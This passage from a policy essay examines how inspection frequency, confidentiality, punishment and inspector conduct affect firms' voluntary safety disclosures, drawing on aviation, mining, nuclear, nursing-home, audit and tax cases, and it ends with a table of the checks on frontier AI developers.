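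Farmers have won a similar limit on inspections. In late 2024 the French government told its local representatives, the prefects, to coordinate administrative inspections so that a farm would normally have no more than one a year. In May 2025 the European Commission proposed a once-a-year principle for on-farm checks linked to EU subsidies. Coordination should reduce the time farmers lose to inspections and the risk that two inspectors give contradictory instructions.

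A strict limit of one visit a year, though, removes the threat of a second inspection. Suppose three agencies each have an independent 30% chance of visiting a farm in a given year. Without coordination, the farm has about a 66% chance of at least one visit, and a visit from one agency in March doesn't rule out another in June. Under the limit, a farmer inspected in March knows that nobody else will come until January. For those nine months, the risk of being caught gives him little reason to report a leaking slurry tank. Agencies can keep most of the savings and some of the threat by combining routine visits but reserving the right to make an occasional unannounced one.

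## How the use made of disclosures affects candour

A farmer deciding whether to report a leaking slurry tank has to consider what the agency will do with his report. It might help him repair the tank and keep his report confidential, or it might fine him, publish his name or pass the report to a neighbour's lawyer. These possibilities can affect his decision more than the number of inspections does, especially if an inspector would probably miss the leak.

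Suppose an airline pilot descends to the wrong altitude without causing harm, and the FAA has a 2% chance of finding out. A suspension would cost her $20,000 in pay, so staying silent costs her $400 on average. If the FAA suspends one in ten pilots who report such mistakes, reporting costs her $2,000 on average. Doubling the number of checks might raise the cost of silence to $800, which is still less than the cost of reporting. She would be better off reporting only if the chance of detection rose above 10%, five times its original level. But the FAA could get the same result without extra checks by promising not to punish pilots who report. If the promise holds even when the FAA also learns of the mistake some other way, reporting saves her the $400.

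### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after its crew and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

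In May 1975 the FAA announced a confidential reporting programme that would not punish the people who used it. But the FAA also enforces the rules against pilots, and *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, quotes its admission that this role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to collect and analyse the reports. NASA says that, under their agreement, the FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System and grants the immunity, while NASA sets the system's policies and runs it.

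The system opened in April 1976, after what AOPA calls a "significant bureaucratic battle" over whether to offer strong immunity. Legislation named NASA as the recipient of the reports instead of just requiring that they go to a third party, so officials could not easily transfer the job to a body that pilots trusted less.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others can report to NASA an incident they caused or saw. They get limited immunity from FAA penalties if they file within 10 days. The FAA may not ask NASA for anything that could identify the people involved, and NASA may not release it, so the immunity matters mainly when the FAA hears about the incident from someone else. The programme does not cover accidents or crimes, and deliberate violations get no immunity.

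NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* reports that monthly submissions rose from about 400 at first to 8,841 in 2023. The programme's newsletter, *CALLBACK*, now puts the figure at over 10,000 a month and the total at more than 2.3 million. Aviation workers are clearly willing to use the system, but the totals don't show what share of incidents they report. Air traffic has also grown since 1976, and the system now takes reports from drone operators. Some pilots probably file mainly for the immunity, when they suspect that a controller noticed their mistake.

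A rise in reports is just as hard to interpret at a hospital that stops punishing staff for reporting mistakes. But medical records can show harm that nobody reported, so reviewers can check whether staff are reporting a larger share of injuries or more injuries are happening.

### When an employer can punish the reporter

American airlines also run their own reporting schemes under the FAA's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). AIN's *Comair Mechanics Pull Out of FAA Safety Program* (2010) explains that these schemes give employees limited immunity from discipline, and that a committee with members from the FAA, the airline and the union reviews the reports. The employer therefore helps decide what happens to a report, which it can't do under NASA's system.

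This arrangement broke down at several airlines. Delta's pilots stopped taking part in 2006. Pilots' schemes at American, Comair and US Airways lapsed in late 2008, when they came up for renewal during disputes between the airlines and their pilots, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2009). American's scheme had run for 14 years and served as a model for other airlines. Its pilots' union accused the company of using the scheme to discipline captains for inadvertent mistakes and wanted stronger job protection for pilots who reported errors, NBC DFW reported. The union's complaint was about discipline by the airline, not FAA penalties or inspections.

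While a scheme was suspended, pilots could still report to NASA but not to their airline's committee. The suspensions show that a dispute over discipline can close a reporting channel altogether, but not how much pilots would have reported to an open scheme they no longer trusted. Unions may also have used the schemes as a bargaining tool, since airlines wanted the reports.

Delta agreed to revive its scheme in January 2009, and American restored its own that March. Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009) welcomed American's decision but called for better protection against courts releasing the data. A pilot may worry about a lawsuit after a crash even if the regulator and the employer keep their promises. Even after these reinstatements, disputes led Comair's mechanics to leave the scheme they had joined in 2008. They left in August 2010 because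 their union no longer believed anyone would run it according to the rules.

### How Southwest's disclosures protected its violations

A regulator can also protect disclosures too generously. When Southwest Airlines admitted in March 2007 that it had missed compulsory crack inspections on some of its Boeing 737s, an FAA inspector let the planes keep flying. The FAA had ordered the inspections after an Aloha Airlines 737 lost a large part of its hull in flight in 1988. The Transportation Department's inspector general told Congress that 46 aircraft had made more than 60,000 flights without the inspections, carrying about 6 million passengers (Scovel, 2008, *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs*). The planes made another 1,451 flights after Southwest told the inspector. When the airline examined them, it found cracks in five.

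The rules of the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme should have prevented those extra flights. An airline that reports a violation receives a letter instead of a fine, but only if

- the violation does not appear intentional;
- the airline stops it immediately and reports it before the FAA learns of it by other means;
- the airline proposes a solution to the underlying problem, with a timetable and a follow-up audit.

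Southwest said in its formal disclosure that it had stopped flying the affected planes. The inspector accepted this even though he knew it was untrue. His office did not obtain the planes' tail numbers for eight months, so it could not check whether the airline had listed them all. Southwest's solution was to remind staff to review safety orders properly and to add one employee to the group that handled them. The inspector could accept the disclosure and close the case without asking a manager.

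Southwest disclosed eight violations of four safety orders between December 2006 and March 2008. The FAA accepted five of those disclosures, and each accepted disclosure protected the airline from a penalty. Southwest went on breaking the same kinds of orders, even though the number of its disclosures made it look unusually open.

Inspections were not a reliable alternative to disclosure at Southwest. FAA inspectors had not reviewed the airline's system for following safety orders since 1999, and 21 key inspections were at least five years overdue. One inspector had raised concerns as early as 2003. After he objected to the handling of the 2007 disclosure, the FAA removed him from his oversight duties for five months while it investigated an anonymous complaint against him. Without the disclosure programme, the FAA might have taken even longer to learn that Southwest had missed required inspections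 of its aircraft.

Scovel recommended that a second official review each disclosure and that inspectors confirm the airline has fixed the cause. He also wanted the FAA to rotate supervisors so they wouldn't grow too close to an airline. The FAA proposed to fine Southwest more than $10 million and announced that senior airline officials would have to make disclosures themselves, according to Defense Daily's *Public Airing of Southwest Maintenance Lapses*.

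The problem still returned. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2010), which handles complaints from federal whistleblowers, announced that the Transportation Department had confirmed a second case in which the FAA knowingly let Southwest disclose a violation and keep flying. A later FAA investigation found that the same local office had accepted several ineligible events as voluntary disclosures, including two accidents in 2019. The original rules were fairly strict, but they depended on officials being willing to refuse disclosures from an airline they worked with every week.

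### Prosecutions in the mines of New South Wales

Mining regulators in New South Wales went from punishing almost nobody to prosecuting individual managers. In 1996, four miners at the Gretley colliery dug into old, flooded workings and drowned. In the previous seven years, 33 people had died in the state's coal mines without any prosecutions. After an inquiry into the disaster, the government set up an investigations unit staffed mostly by former police officers. Prosecutors won 33 cases between 1999 and August 2008, some against managers who had been negligent but not reckless.

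Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Regulation and the Role of Trust*, studied how this affected relations between mines and inspectors. They drew on 151 interviews, split about equally between managers and other employees, at 13 mine sites owned by three companies. They also interviewed 12 corporate managers, 10 inspectors and 8 union officials. For the period before Gretley, they used people's recollections and older documents, including the records of a parliamentary inquiry into an asbestos mine. Inspectors had routinely warned the asbestos mine before visiting, which gave it time to clean up and hide breaches.

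Managers and inspectors agreed that mines had become much less open. Inspectors recalled that mines used to answer questions and hand over documents voluntarily. One inspector estimated that managers now refused to talk without a lawyer 10% to 20% of the time. A corporate executive acknowledged that his company was reluctant to disclose everything. Companies had begun to involve lawyers from the start of accident investigations, which they had rarely done before. One company complained that the lessons of fatal accidents took more than two years to reach other mines, because defendants said little until their cases were over.

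The prosecutions may also have discouraged reports of less serious events. One interviewee pointed out that officials now investigated incidents in which nobody was seriously harmed, and feared that people would stop reporting such incidents.

Inspectors visited most sizeable mines about every six weeks, but the managers' main grievance was the risk of prosecution for accidents they didn't consider their fault. They also accused the department of going back on informal promises about changes to the regulations, and some regional inspectors of quoting private conversations in official letters. The letters gave managers a particular reason to say less, because other people might read their private remarks.

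Engineering inspectors kept more of the mines' trust. They met representatives of every mine in their district, usually four times a year, and told them they could raise problems without fear of prosecution. Nobody took minutes. Attendance was reportedly between 95% and 100%, and participants described the meetings as frank. The promise probably helped, but these inspectors also dealt mostly with fellow engineers, some of whom they had known for years.

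The agreement between managers and inspectors is persuasive because many of them distrusted each other. However, a count of what mines disclosed before and after Gretley would be stronger evidence, and people may remember the past as friendlier than it was. Mining companies were campaigning against the prosecutions at the time, which gave them a reason to emphasise the harm. A coal industry research programme also helped pay for the study. Gunningham and Sinclair found no credible statistics on whether the loss of trust had made mines more dangerous.

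Under the old system, managers could safely be open with inspectors because the inspectors almost never acted on what they heard, but this openness did not prevent the 33 deaths. Gunningham and Sinclair conclude that both extremes failed.

Mistrust can also stop information before it reaches a regulator. In *A Cluster of Mistrust*, Gunningham and Sinclair cite an investigation into the collapse of the Beaconsfield gold mine in Tasmania, which found that mistrust had undermined safety reporting before the accident. A promise of leniency won't lead a company to disclose a hazard, such as a cracked roof, that workers haven't reported to their managers.

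### Confidential reports from nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees the country's nuclear power plants, but their operators also examine one another's failures in private. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the industry formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation to which every operator belongs. INPO collects information about significant events at plants, asks employees for candid comments and sends its reports to its members. It also gives the reports to the NRC, on condition that the commission doesn't pass them on to anyone else, including the public, without INPO's consent.

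In 1984 a group called the Critical Mass Energy Project asked for the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The commission refused, and the group sued. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the commission by seven votes to four.

Until then, an agency that wanted to keep a firm's commercial information secret generally had to show that releasing it would probably make such information harder to obtain in future or seriously harm the firm's competitive position. The court kept this test for information that firms must provide. For information they volunteer, the court required the agency to show only that the firm would not normally release it to the public.

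The majority called it "common sense" that firms would stop cooperating if the government published what they had told it in confidence. An earlier panel of the same court had asked for testimony from ordinary plant employees about whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO. The majority's decision did more than any other to protect voluntary disclosure, but its new rule made that testimony unnecessary, so the court never tested whether people would have disclosed less without the protection.

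Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the court, wrote the dissent. She noted that the commission had conceded it could compel operators to hand over the reports, and argued that publishing them would serve the Act's purpose by helping people judge whether the commission was doing its job. She also objected that a firm could now make a whole category of information confidential by withholding it long enough to establish a custom. She cited a court decision that the Food and Drug Administration could not withhold voluntarily submitted animal tests and complaint surveys about silicone breast implants. Under the majority's rule, the agency would have had a stronger case for withholding them.

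Critical Mass also alleged that the commission had planned much wider compulsory reporting until INPO offered to run a voluntary system instead. The majority replied that the Act doesn't oblige agencies to use their powers to make as much information public as possible.

Ginsburg's point about compulsion is weaker if the reports depend on what employees choose to say. The commission could force an operator to hand over a finished report, but could much less easily force a technician to admit that he had ignored an alarm because it went off every night. INPO might also write blander reports if it expected them to become public. Her argument that secrecy hides the regulator's own failures is harder to answer, as the Southwest case shows.

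The Supreme Court changed the law again in 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, agencies no longer have to show competitive harm even for information that firms must provide. Commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy. But if an agency tells firms in advance that it will publish what they submit, the information loses this protection. A regulator can therefore decide before it asks for information which facts it will publish and which it will keep confidential.

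### Limiting what confidentiality hides

Whether confidentiality helps the public depends on what the regulator does with the information. Suppose firms know of 100 hidden faults. If the regulator publishes every report with the firm's name, firms disclose 10, and public pressure gets all 10 repaired. If it keeps reports confidential, firms disclose 60. Confidentiality then serves the public better if the regulator gets more than 10 of those 60 repaired. If it gets half of them repaired, it prevents three times as much harm as publication would. A regulator that accepts firms' promises without checking them, as the FAA did at Southwest, could easily prevent less harm than publication would.

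Regulators can limit the damage by refusing to protect deliberate acts, but somebody has to decide which acts were deliberate. American's pilots objected to any process that could label them reckless, and a vague exclusion may frighten people who made honest mistakes. Gunningham and Sinclair recommend that mining prosecutors consider how much risk a company created, its past record and how far it was to blame, whether or not anyone was hurt. A manager who ignored repeated warnings could then face prosecution even if no accident happened, while a careful manager would have less to fear from reporting one.

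Filing deadlines prevent people from waiting to see whether they will be caught. A pilot who has 10 days to file with NASA may have to decide before she knows whether the FAA noticed her mistake. For firms, the deadline for correcting the violation matters at least as much. If the FAA had required Southwest to send each plane's tail number and inspection date within a few days to keep its immunity, the airline would have had to ground or inspect the planes promptly.

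Publishing reports without names lets others learn from them. NASA removes identifying details before it analyses the reports it receives, and a database holds reports going back to 1988. A warning like the United crew's could now reach other airlines without exposing the pilots. This works less well in an industry with few firms, where, for example, a detailed account of an unusual reactor shutdown could identify the plant even without its name. The regulator may then have to delay publication or combine several events in one report.

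Passengers can't tell from anonymous reports which airline to avoid, or whether the regulator is doing its job. An agency could help them judge by publishing how many disclosures it has accepted from each firm, how many concerned a repeated violation and how many repairs it has checked, without releasing what any employee said. For Southwest, these figures would have shown that the FAA had accepted five disclosures of violated safety orders in about 15 months.

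## How inspectors' conduct changes the response

After the prosecutions in New South Wales, mine managers became wary of the department's investigators but kept talking frankly to its engineering inspectors. Both groups worked for the same regulator and dealt with the same mines, so the number of visits can't easily explain the difference. The engineers had promised not to prosecute, but managers may also have responded to how the engineers treated them.

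### Fairness, persuasion and trust

Suppose two inspectors each fine a plant $10,000. One listens to the manager, explains her reasons and tells him how to appeal, while the other just sends a bill. Procedural justice theory, which concerns how fairly people think an authority treats them regardless of what it decides, predicts that the first manager will comply more willingly in future. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, divide procedural justice into six parts: whether inspectors treat firms consistently, get their decisions right, correct mistakes, let firms have a say, avoid bias and respect people's rights. They quote the head of an American nursing home association, who said that an administrator who thought a fine unfair would take the money out of the patients' food budget and blame the regulator.

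Under responsive regulation, which Ayres and Braithwaite set out in a 1992 book, an inspector should begin with persuasion and move on to warnings, fines and finally closure only if the firm doesn't improve. If it starts to cooperate, she should ease off. The steps form a pyramid because she should settle most cases with persuasion, the bottom step.

Inspectors can sometimes move up the enforcement pyramid without much legal power. English nursing home inspectors had weak powers, but *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) describes how they would follow a failed inspection with another visit, then a stern letter from a senior official, then increasingly formal meetings. If that failed, they might write a scathing report that would worry the home's bank and the hospitals that sent it residents.

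Persuasion is less likely to work if the firm doubts that inspectors will take further action. The same book describes inspectors in a large American city who thought a home should probably close but did little about it, because a lawyer had recently given them a hard time over another case. After an earlier round of enforcement, the home had set goals for its residents, as required, but chose ones it could easily meet, such as "Smoke in room only 3 days a week."

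That home had complied on paper. The "slippery slope" model from tax psychology distinguishes this kind of compliance from the willing kind. An authority's power produces enforced compliance, in which people do what it can check. Trust in the authority produces voluntary compliance, in which they also do what it can't check. Overall compliance can be high if either power or trust is high, and falls when both are low.

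The difference matters more for disclosure than for tax payments. Suppose a plant's staff know 100 things a regulator would want to know, of which 60 are in the records and 40 are only in people's heads. A powerful but distrusted regulator might get 90% of what is in the records and 5% of the rest, or 56 in all. A trusted regulator with weaker powers might get 80% of what is in the records and 60% of the rest, or 72. The powerful regulator would score higher on any test of how fully firms hand over their records, but it would know less about the plant.

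### Trust and praise in Australian nursing homes

The most detailed test of these ideas began in 1987, when the Australian government took over nursing home inspections from the states. It replaced the old rules with 31 standards for residents' outcomes, such as their health care, privacy and freedom of choice. A team of at least two inspectors, including a nurse, visited each home for an average of six and a half hours, rated it on every standard and discussed the ratings with the staff.

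Researchers followed 410 homes around Australia's four largest cities. Inspectors returned to 341 of them, mostly 18 to 20 months later, which let the researchers compare each home's scores on the 31 standards across the two visits. The scores were unusually reliable. When independent inspectors rated 50 of the homes again, their scores had a correlation of at least 0.93 with the original ones.

In *Trust and Compliance*, Braithwaite and Makkai (1994) asked whether firms abuse an inspector's trust or repay it. They measured trust by whether managers believed the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. Nursing homes whose managers believed this later complied better. Braithwaite and Makkai recommend that regulators begin with dialogue and trust and become more punitive if a firm abuses them, as responsive regulation also advises.

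However, inspectors were more distrustful of homes that seemed at risk of slipping into poor care. Some of those homes might have got worse regardless of how inspectors behaved, and managers of others may have felt distrusted because they knew they had something to hide. Comparing each home with its own earlier score reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because inspectors can notice signs of decline that the score doesn't yet show.

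Fairness had a weaker effect than trust in the same homes. Directors who thought the inspectors were fair were much more satisfied with the system. Satisfaction had a correlation of 0.54 with fairness, but only 0.15 with the home's latest score. But when Makkai and Braithwaite combined five of the six parts of fairness into one measure, it did not predict whether a home's compliance improved. A regulator could therefore make its inspections more popular without improving compliance.

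Having a say was the only part of fairness associated with improvement. The researchers tested each part separately, which gave them roughly a one-in-four chance of finding at least one "significant" result by luck if none of the parts mattered. However, they had expected this part to matter most, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Inspectors might also have raised a home's score because its director argued well, but doing so often would almost certainly have made the scores less reliable. Directors answered the fairness questions after the second inspection, so those who had just received a good report may have been more inclined to say that the inspectors had listened. This possibility is harder to dismiss than the other two.

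Praise had a clearer effect. Inspectors reported how often they used eight kinds of encouragement, such as giving credit where it was due. One standard deviation more praise was associated with meeting about one and a half more of the 31 standards. The inspectors described their own behaviour, so this result doesn't depend on directors' memories. However, inspectors may find more to praise in a home that is already improving.

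Fear of punishment had no detectable effect on improvement. But Braithwaite and Makkai's *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* found some evidence that nursing homes complied better when their directors thought inspectors were likely to detect violations. The likelihood and severity of punishment made no difference. Considerate inspectors therefore still need to be good at finding violations.

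Most of these results are about compliance, but *Why openness with health inspectors pays*, a paper from the same project, deals with candour. It examines the quality of the information that the inspection teams obtained. Good homes were typically open with inspectors, and poor ones typically were not. The paper argues that openness improves care, because inspectors who know what is going on can help, and that it protects a home from being labelled a problem facility that covers things up. The second benefit makes the first harder to establish, because if inspectors mark down homes that seem evasive, openness will go with better scores even where the care is the same.

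The homes are also not an independent test of responsive regulation, because Ayres and Braithwaite used data from them in several chapters of the book that set out the theory. There is some support from elsewhere. According to American University's summary of their research, Amirkhanyan and her coauthors found that organisations are more likely to cooperate with regulators they consider fair and competent, and recommended better training for nursing home inspectors. But Braithwaite and Braithwaite found in a review that the best approach varied by field. Deterrence had modest benefits in workplace safety, while nuclear safety improved after a move towards industry self-regulation.

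### Cooperation and self-audits at chemical plants

A firm can't disclose a fault it hasn't found, so it matters whether an inspector's manner affects how hard the firm looks. Earnhart and Glicksman (2015), in *Extent of Cooperative Enforcement*, studied how often American chemical plants audited their own compliance with wastewater limits. Plants that had a cooperative relationship with their regulator generally audited themselves more often. A stable, high-quality relationship also went with more self-audits. Surprisingly, a completely fair relationship went with fewer, perhaps because a plant that trusts its regulator to be fair feels less need to collect evidence to defend itself.

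These results held only where monitoring and enforcement were fairly light. Where they were strong enough, the results appeared to reverse, and a cooperative relationship was associated with fewer self-audits. This may be because a plant with frequent, friendly inspections relies on the inspectors to find its faults.

The reversal matters because its adverse effect is most likely among frequently audited firms, so a regulator can't assume that friendlier inspectors will make up for heavy inspection. However, the study measured only how often plants audited themselves, which doesn't show whether they disclosed anything to the regulator.

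### When inspectors become harsher

In Australia, the corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), inspects the firms that audit companies' published accounts. Dowling, Knechel and Moroney (2018), in *Public Oversight of Audit Firms*, applied the slippery slope model to interviews with regulators and audit firm partners. The partners thought ASIC had become less collaborative and more coercive, and that this had hindered trust and created a climate of forced compliance.

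In 2008 ASIC described the auditing profession as skilled and committed to quality. According to Monash Business School's *Regulator's tough love is a slippery slope*, the researchers interviewed four regulators and 11 partners in 2012 and 2013. ASIC's tone later became even harsher, and in October 2017 its chairman called the quality of Australian auditing "appalling".

The partners objected most to how inspectors treated written records. If an auditor had questioned a client's figures but hadn't written this down, ASIC assumed it hadn't happened. Firms responded with compulsory checklists and other procedures that made their compliance easier to see. Moroney argues that this took auditors' attention away from the judging and investigating they are supposed to do. Some partners also thought the inspectors lacked the expertise to understand complex audits. Some accused ASIC of needing to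 keep finding something wrong, which ASIC denies.

This is close to what the slippery slope model predicts when power grows and trust shrinks, since the firms put more effort into what ASIC could see. But the partners had an interest in gentler inspections, and interviews with 11 of them can't show whether audits got worse. ASIC's rule about records also has a reasonable defence, because without a written record an inspector can't tell whether an auditor asked hard questions.

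The US corporate tax executives interviewed for *Tax audits and the policing of corporate taxes* (Seidman, Sinha and Stomberg, 2025) felt that tax police were targeting them and that they had to defend their positions. They prepared documents, consulted other companies and outside advisers, and taught the agents about the issues. They also acted strategically to get favourable outcomes, and appealed or went to court when they thought an outcome was unfair.

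An executive who teaches an agent about a transaction gives him information, some of which the agent may not have asked for. But an executive who is defending a position will choose facts that support it, so the company can seem very forthcoming without mentioning the deduction it is most worried about. Seidman and colleagues argue that fairer treatment may make companies more cooperative and more willing to accept the audit's result, which would save both sides time. Their interviewees saw tax audits as redundant because financial auditors had already examined the same tax positions.

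ASIC and the audit firms have tried to repair their relationship. By 2018 they had held three annual round-table discussions, where Moroney saw a real effort to agree on what the auditing standards meant. ASIC has since reduced its scrutiny. The Parliament of Australia's *Update on the regulation of auditing in Australia inquiry* says that ASIC has not published individual firms' results since June 2022. Starling Insights' *Australia's ASIC Faces Criticism Over Audit Supervision* reports that ASIC reviewed 15 audit files in 2022–23, compared with 45 in the previous two years. Doug Niven, ASIC's former chief accountant, warned that people could see the reduction as a response to auditors' complaints. A harsh regulator can overcorrect and become too accommodating, and firms have a reason to call any strict inspector unfair.

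### When the relationship becomes too close

*The valley of trust* (Aven, Morse and Iorio, 2021) found that commercial banks' auditors missed the most infractions when trust was either low or high, so more trust isn't always better. The study used financial restatements to measure the auditors' failures, since a restatement usually means that an error got past the auditor. In a new relationship, auditors make honest mistakes because they don't yet know the firm or have its full cooperation. In a very close one, they may be biased towards the firm, check less carefully or even collude with it.

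These two kinds of failure can produce a turning point. Suppose, for example, that in his nth year of auditing a firm, an auditor misses 20/n percent of faults because he is unfamiliar with the firm and another 2n percent because he has become complacent.

| Year | Missed through unfamiliarity | Missed through complacency | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 22% |
| 2 | 10% | 4% | 14% |
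| 3 | 6.7% | 6% | 12.7% |
| 5 | 4% | 10% | 14% |
| 10 | 2% | 20% | 22% |

With these numbers, an auditor misses the fewest faults in year three and by year ten misses 22%, the same as at the start. Changing auditors every five years gives the lowest possible average, 15.1% of faults missed, compared with 16.2% for changes every three years and 16.9% for changes every ten. The best time to change comes somewhat after year three because each new auditor starts by missing 22% again.

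Aven and colleagues think there may be an ideal length for an inspector's relationship with a firm. It probably varies, since an inspector can get to know a small bakery in a day but may need years to understand a bank. Morse warns that compulsory rotation of inspectors may prevent failures caused by bias while adding honest mistakes, according to *Study considers double-edged sword of trust in regulatory agencies' monitoring of firms*.

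Restatements probably understate the danger of closeness. A company can correct an error only after somebody discovers it, and an auditor who has overlooked the error for years may be the least likely to find it. The survey of accountants and the online simulation produced the same U-shaped pattern without relying on restatements. However, the simulation took only 30 minutes, so it could only imitate a long relationship. Banks also pay their auditors, which gives those auditors a reason to be lenient that public inspectors don't have.

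Public inspectors can still get too close to the firms they inspect, as the FAA office that oversaw Southwest did. The Australian government had planned to raise standards over time in its nursing home programme, which produced much of the evidence in favour of trust. Braithwaite and colleagues report that this didn't happen for most of the 1990s, because the industry had captured the initiative. Good relations between individual inspectors and managers may have helped particular homes improve while the industry's influence kept the standards from rising.

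A regulator could keep an inspector who knows the firm and occasionally send a newcomer to check the same things. In the example, the familiar inspector misses 14% of faults in year five and a newcomer misses 22%. If their mistakes are independent, together they would miss about 3%. Staff would still have someone they knew to confide in. They might resent the newcomer less if the regulator sent one to every firm from time to time, since people in the laboratory games accepted control more readily when they weren't singled out for it.

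### Exchanging disclosure for fewer audits

Cooperative compliance turns a good relationship into a bargain in which the firm discloses early and fully, and in return the regulator checks less or settles questions sooner. The Dutch tax authority began using this approach in 2005 with horizontal monitoring, in which a company agrees to raise doubtful tax positions as they arise and the authority agrees to respond quickly and do fewer audits. Austria started a pilot in 2011 and wrote its version into law from 2019, for large companies that can show they have good internal controls over their taxes. The American Compliance Assurance Process (CAP) also dates from 2005. Companies tell the IRS about important transactions during the year, and the two sides try to agree on how to tax them before the company files its return.

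These programmes are hard to evaluate because nobody assigns companies to them at random. The authority admits companies it considers suitable, and companies apply only if they expect to benefit. *Does Voluntary Private Tax Disclosure Reduce IRS Audit Risk?* cites research finding that companies with moderately uncertain tax positions were more likely to join CAP than the most cautious or most aggressive companies. A very cautious company has few questions to settle, while a very aggressive one may not want the IRS to look closely.

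Suppose the companies that join a programme had been underpaying their tax by 4%, and those that stay out by 10%. Even if the programme changes nothing, comparing members with non-members will make it look as though membership reduces underpayment by six percentage points. Following the same companies before and after they join would remove that error, but the result would still be misleading if companies join when they have already decided to become more careful.

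Few published studies look at what happens to companies that voluntarily and privately disclose information to a tax authority. *Does Voluntary Private Tax Disclosure Reduce IRS Audit Risk?* (2026) examines private letter rulings, a simpler exchange than CAP. An American company can describe a planned transaction to the IRS and ask for a ruling on how it will be taxed. The ruling binds the IRS as long as the company carries out the transaction as described. To get this certainty, the company has to reveal a position that the IRS might never have noticed.

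The study used a language model to find public companies that mentioned such rulings in their financial filings, and compared them with similar companies that didn't. After a company first disclosed a ruling, its chance of an IRS audit fell by 3.9 percentage points from a baseline of 16.9%, or almost a quarter. The company's tax behaviour didn't measurably change, so the IRS seems to have been responding to the disclosure rather than to more cautious tax planning.

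Companies that ask for rulings may differ from others in ways that also make an audit less likely. To test for this, the study looked at companies that had obtained rulings from foreign tax authorities. These companies should want certainty just as much, but they had told the IRS nothing. The study also looked at companies that had paid lawyers or accountants for a private opinion. Neither group had fewer IRS audits afterwards, which makes it more likely that telling the IRS was what reduced audits.

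But the result is far from settled. A 2025 study by Gardner, Polk and Yazzie found the opposite, that companies seeking rulings attracted more attention from the IRS. The 2026 study relies on companies' filings to identify audits, so it can miss some. Just over half of the rulings concerned reorganisations, which change a company in many other ways, although the result was similar when those rulings were excluded.

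The reduction in audits was concentrated in the smaller half of the companies. This matched the study's prediction, because the IRS audits large companies so consistently that disclosure may not lower their risk. The companies audited most often therefore seem to get the least in return for volunteering information. A regulator that intends to examine a firm every year, whatever the firm discloses, can't offer fewer audits as a reward and would have to offer something else, such as quicker answers or a narrower audit.

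CAP is meant to offer large companies something like this, but its members may now be facing more questions. Morgan Lewis' *Corporate Audits Remain High-Impact Despite Lower Audit Counts and Smaller Year-End Workforce* (2026) says that more than 100 taxpayers remain in the programme. The law firm understands that many of the IRS agents involved have become more engaged and have sent significantly more requests for information, even though the IRS's examination and collection staff shrank from 38,991 to 29,722 during the 2025 fiscal year.

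Lawyers who advise companies on audits have the impression that IRS agents are asking more questions, but they give no count of the requests. More questions could mean that agents are finally paying proper attention to what companies disclose, or that the IRS is taking the disclosures without easing its audits. A company that joined to avoid long audits may not care which explanation is right. It could leave the programme, or stay and disclose nothing until agents ask.

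## Who checks frontier AI developers, and what they have disclosed

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. They don't have the decades of audit history that large American companies had with the IRS before it offered them a deal. Most of the rules for checking AI developers took effect in 2025 or later, and some had not yet taken effect in December 2026.

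The American state laws define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Their heaviest duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Check | Who performs it | What it covers | How often | Is it binding? | What developers report, and who sees it | Overlap |
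|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | Risk assessment, security, outside evaluation, serious incidents | When the office asks | Yes, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Answers and incident reports, to the AI Office | Incident reports, with all three states |
| California SB 53 | No auditor; the state's emergency office receives reports | Catastrophic risks, critical safety incidents | Framework reviewed yearly; incidents within 15 days | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | Framework and release reports to the public; risk summaries and incidents to the state | Nearly all of it, with New York and Illinois |
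| New York RAISE Act | A new state office, DIGIT | As in California | Risk summaries quarterly; incidents within 72 hours | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | As in California, but to DIGIT | Nearly all of it, with California and Illinois |
| Illinois SB 315, reports | The state's emergency agency and attorney general | As in California | Incidents within 72 hours | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | As in California, but to Illinois officials | Nearly all of it, with California and New York |
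| Illinois SB 315, audit | A private auditor hired by the developer | Compliance with the law, internal controls | Yearly | Yes, from 1 January 2028 | Audit report to the state; redacted version to the public | None with other states; perhaps with the White House accord |
| White House accord | An outside auditor and a board committee | Internal controls | No legal schedule | No | No legal duty to report | Perhaps with the Illinois audit |
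| UK and US government institutes | Government researchers | Dangerous abilities, such as hacking | Some new models | No | Results to the institute, some later published | With each other and with private evaluators |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside the company | The company's AI development | Continuous, if it works as pledged | No | No legal duty to report | With the government institutes |
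| Federal Trade Commission | Commission staff | Possible harm to consumers | One investigation, begun in summer 2026 | Yes | Documents, to the commission | With the EU's questions about the same incidents |

### The EU's first requests

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of the riskiest models must assess and reduce the risks, have outsiders test the models and report serious incidents. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a Commission spokesman said in September that the office could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases.

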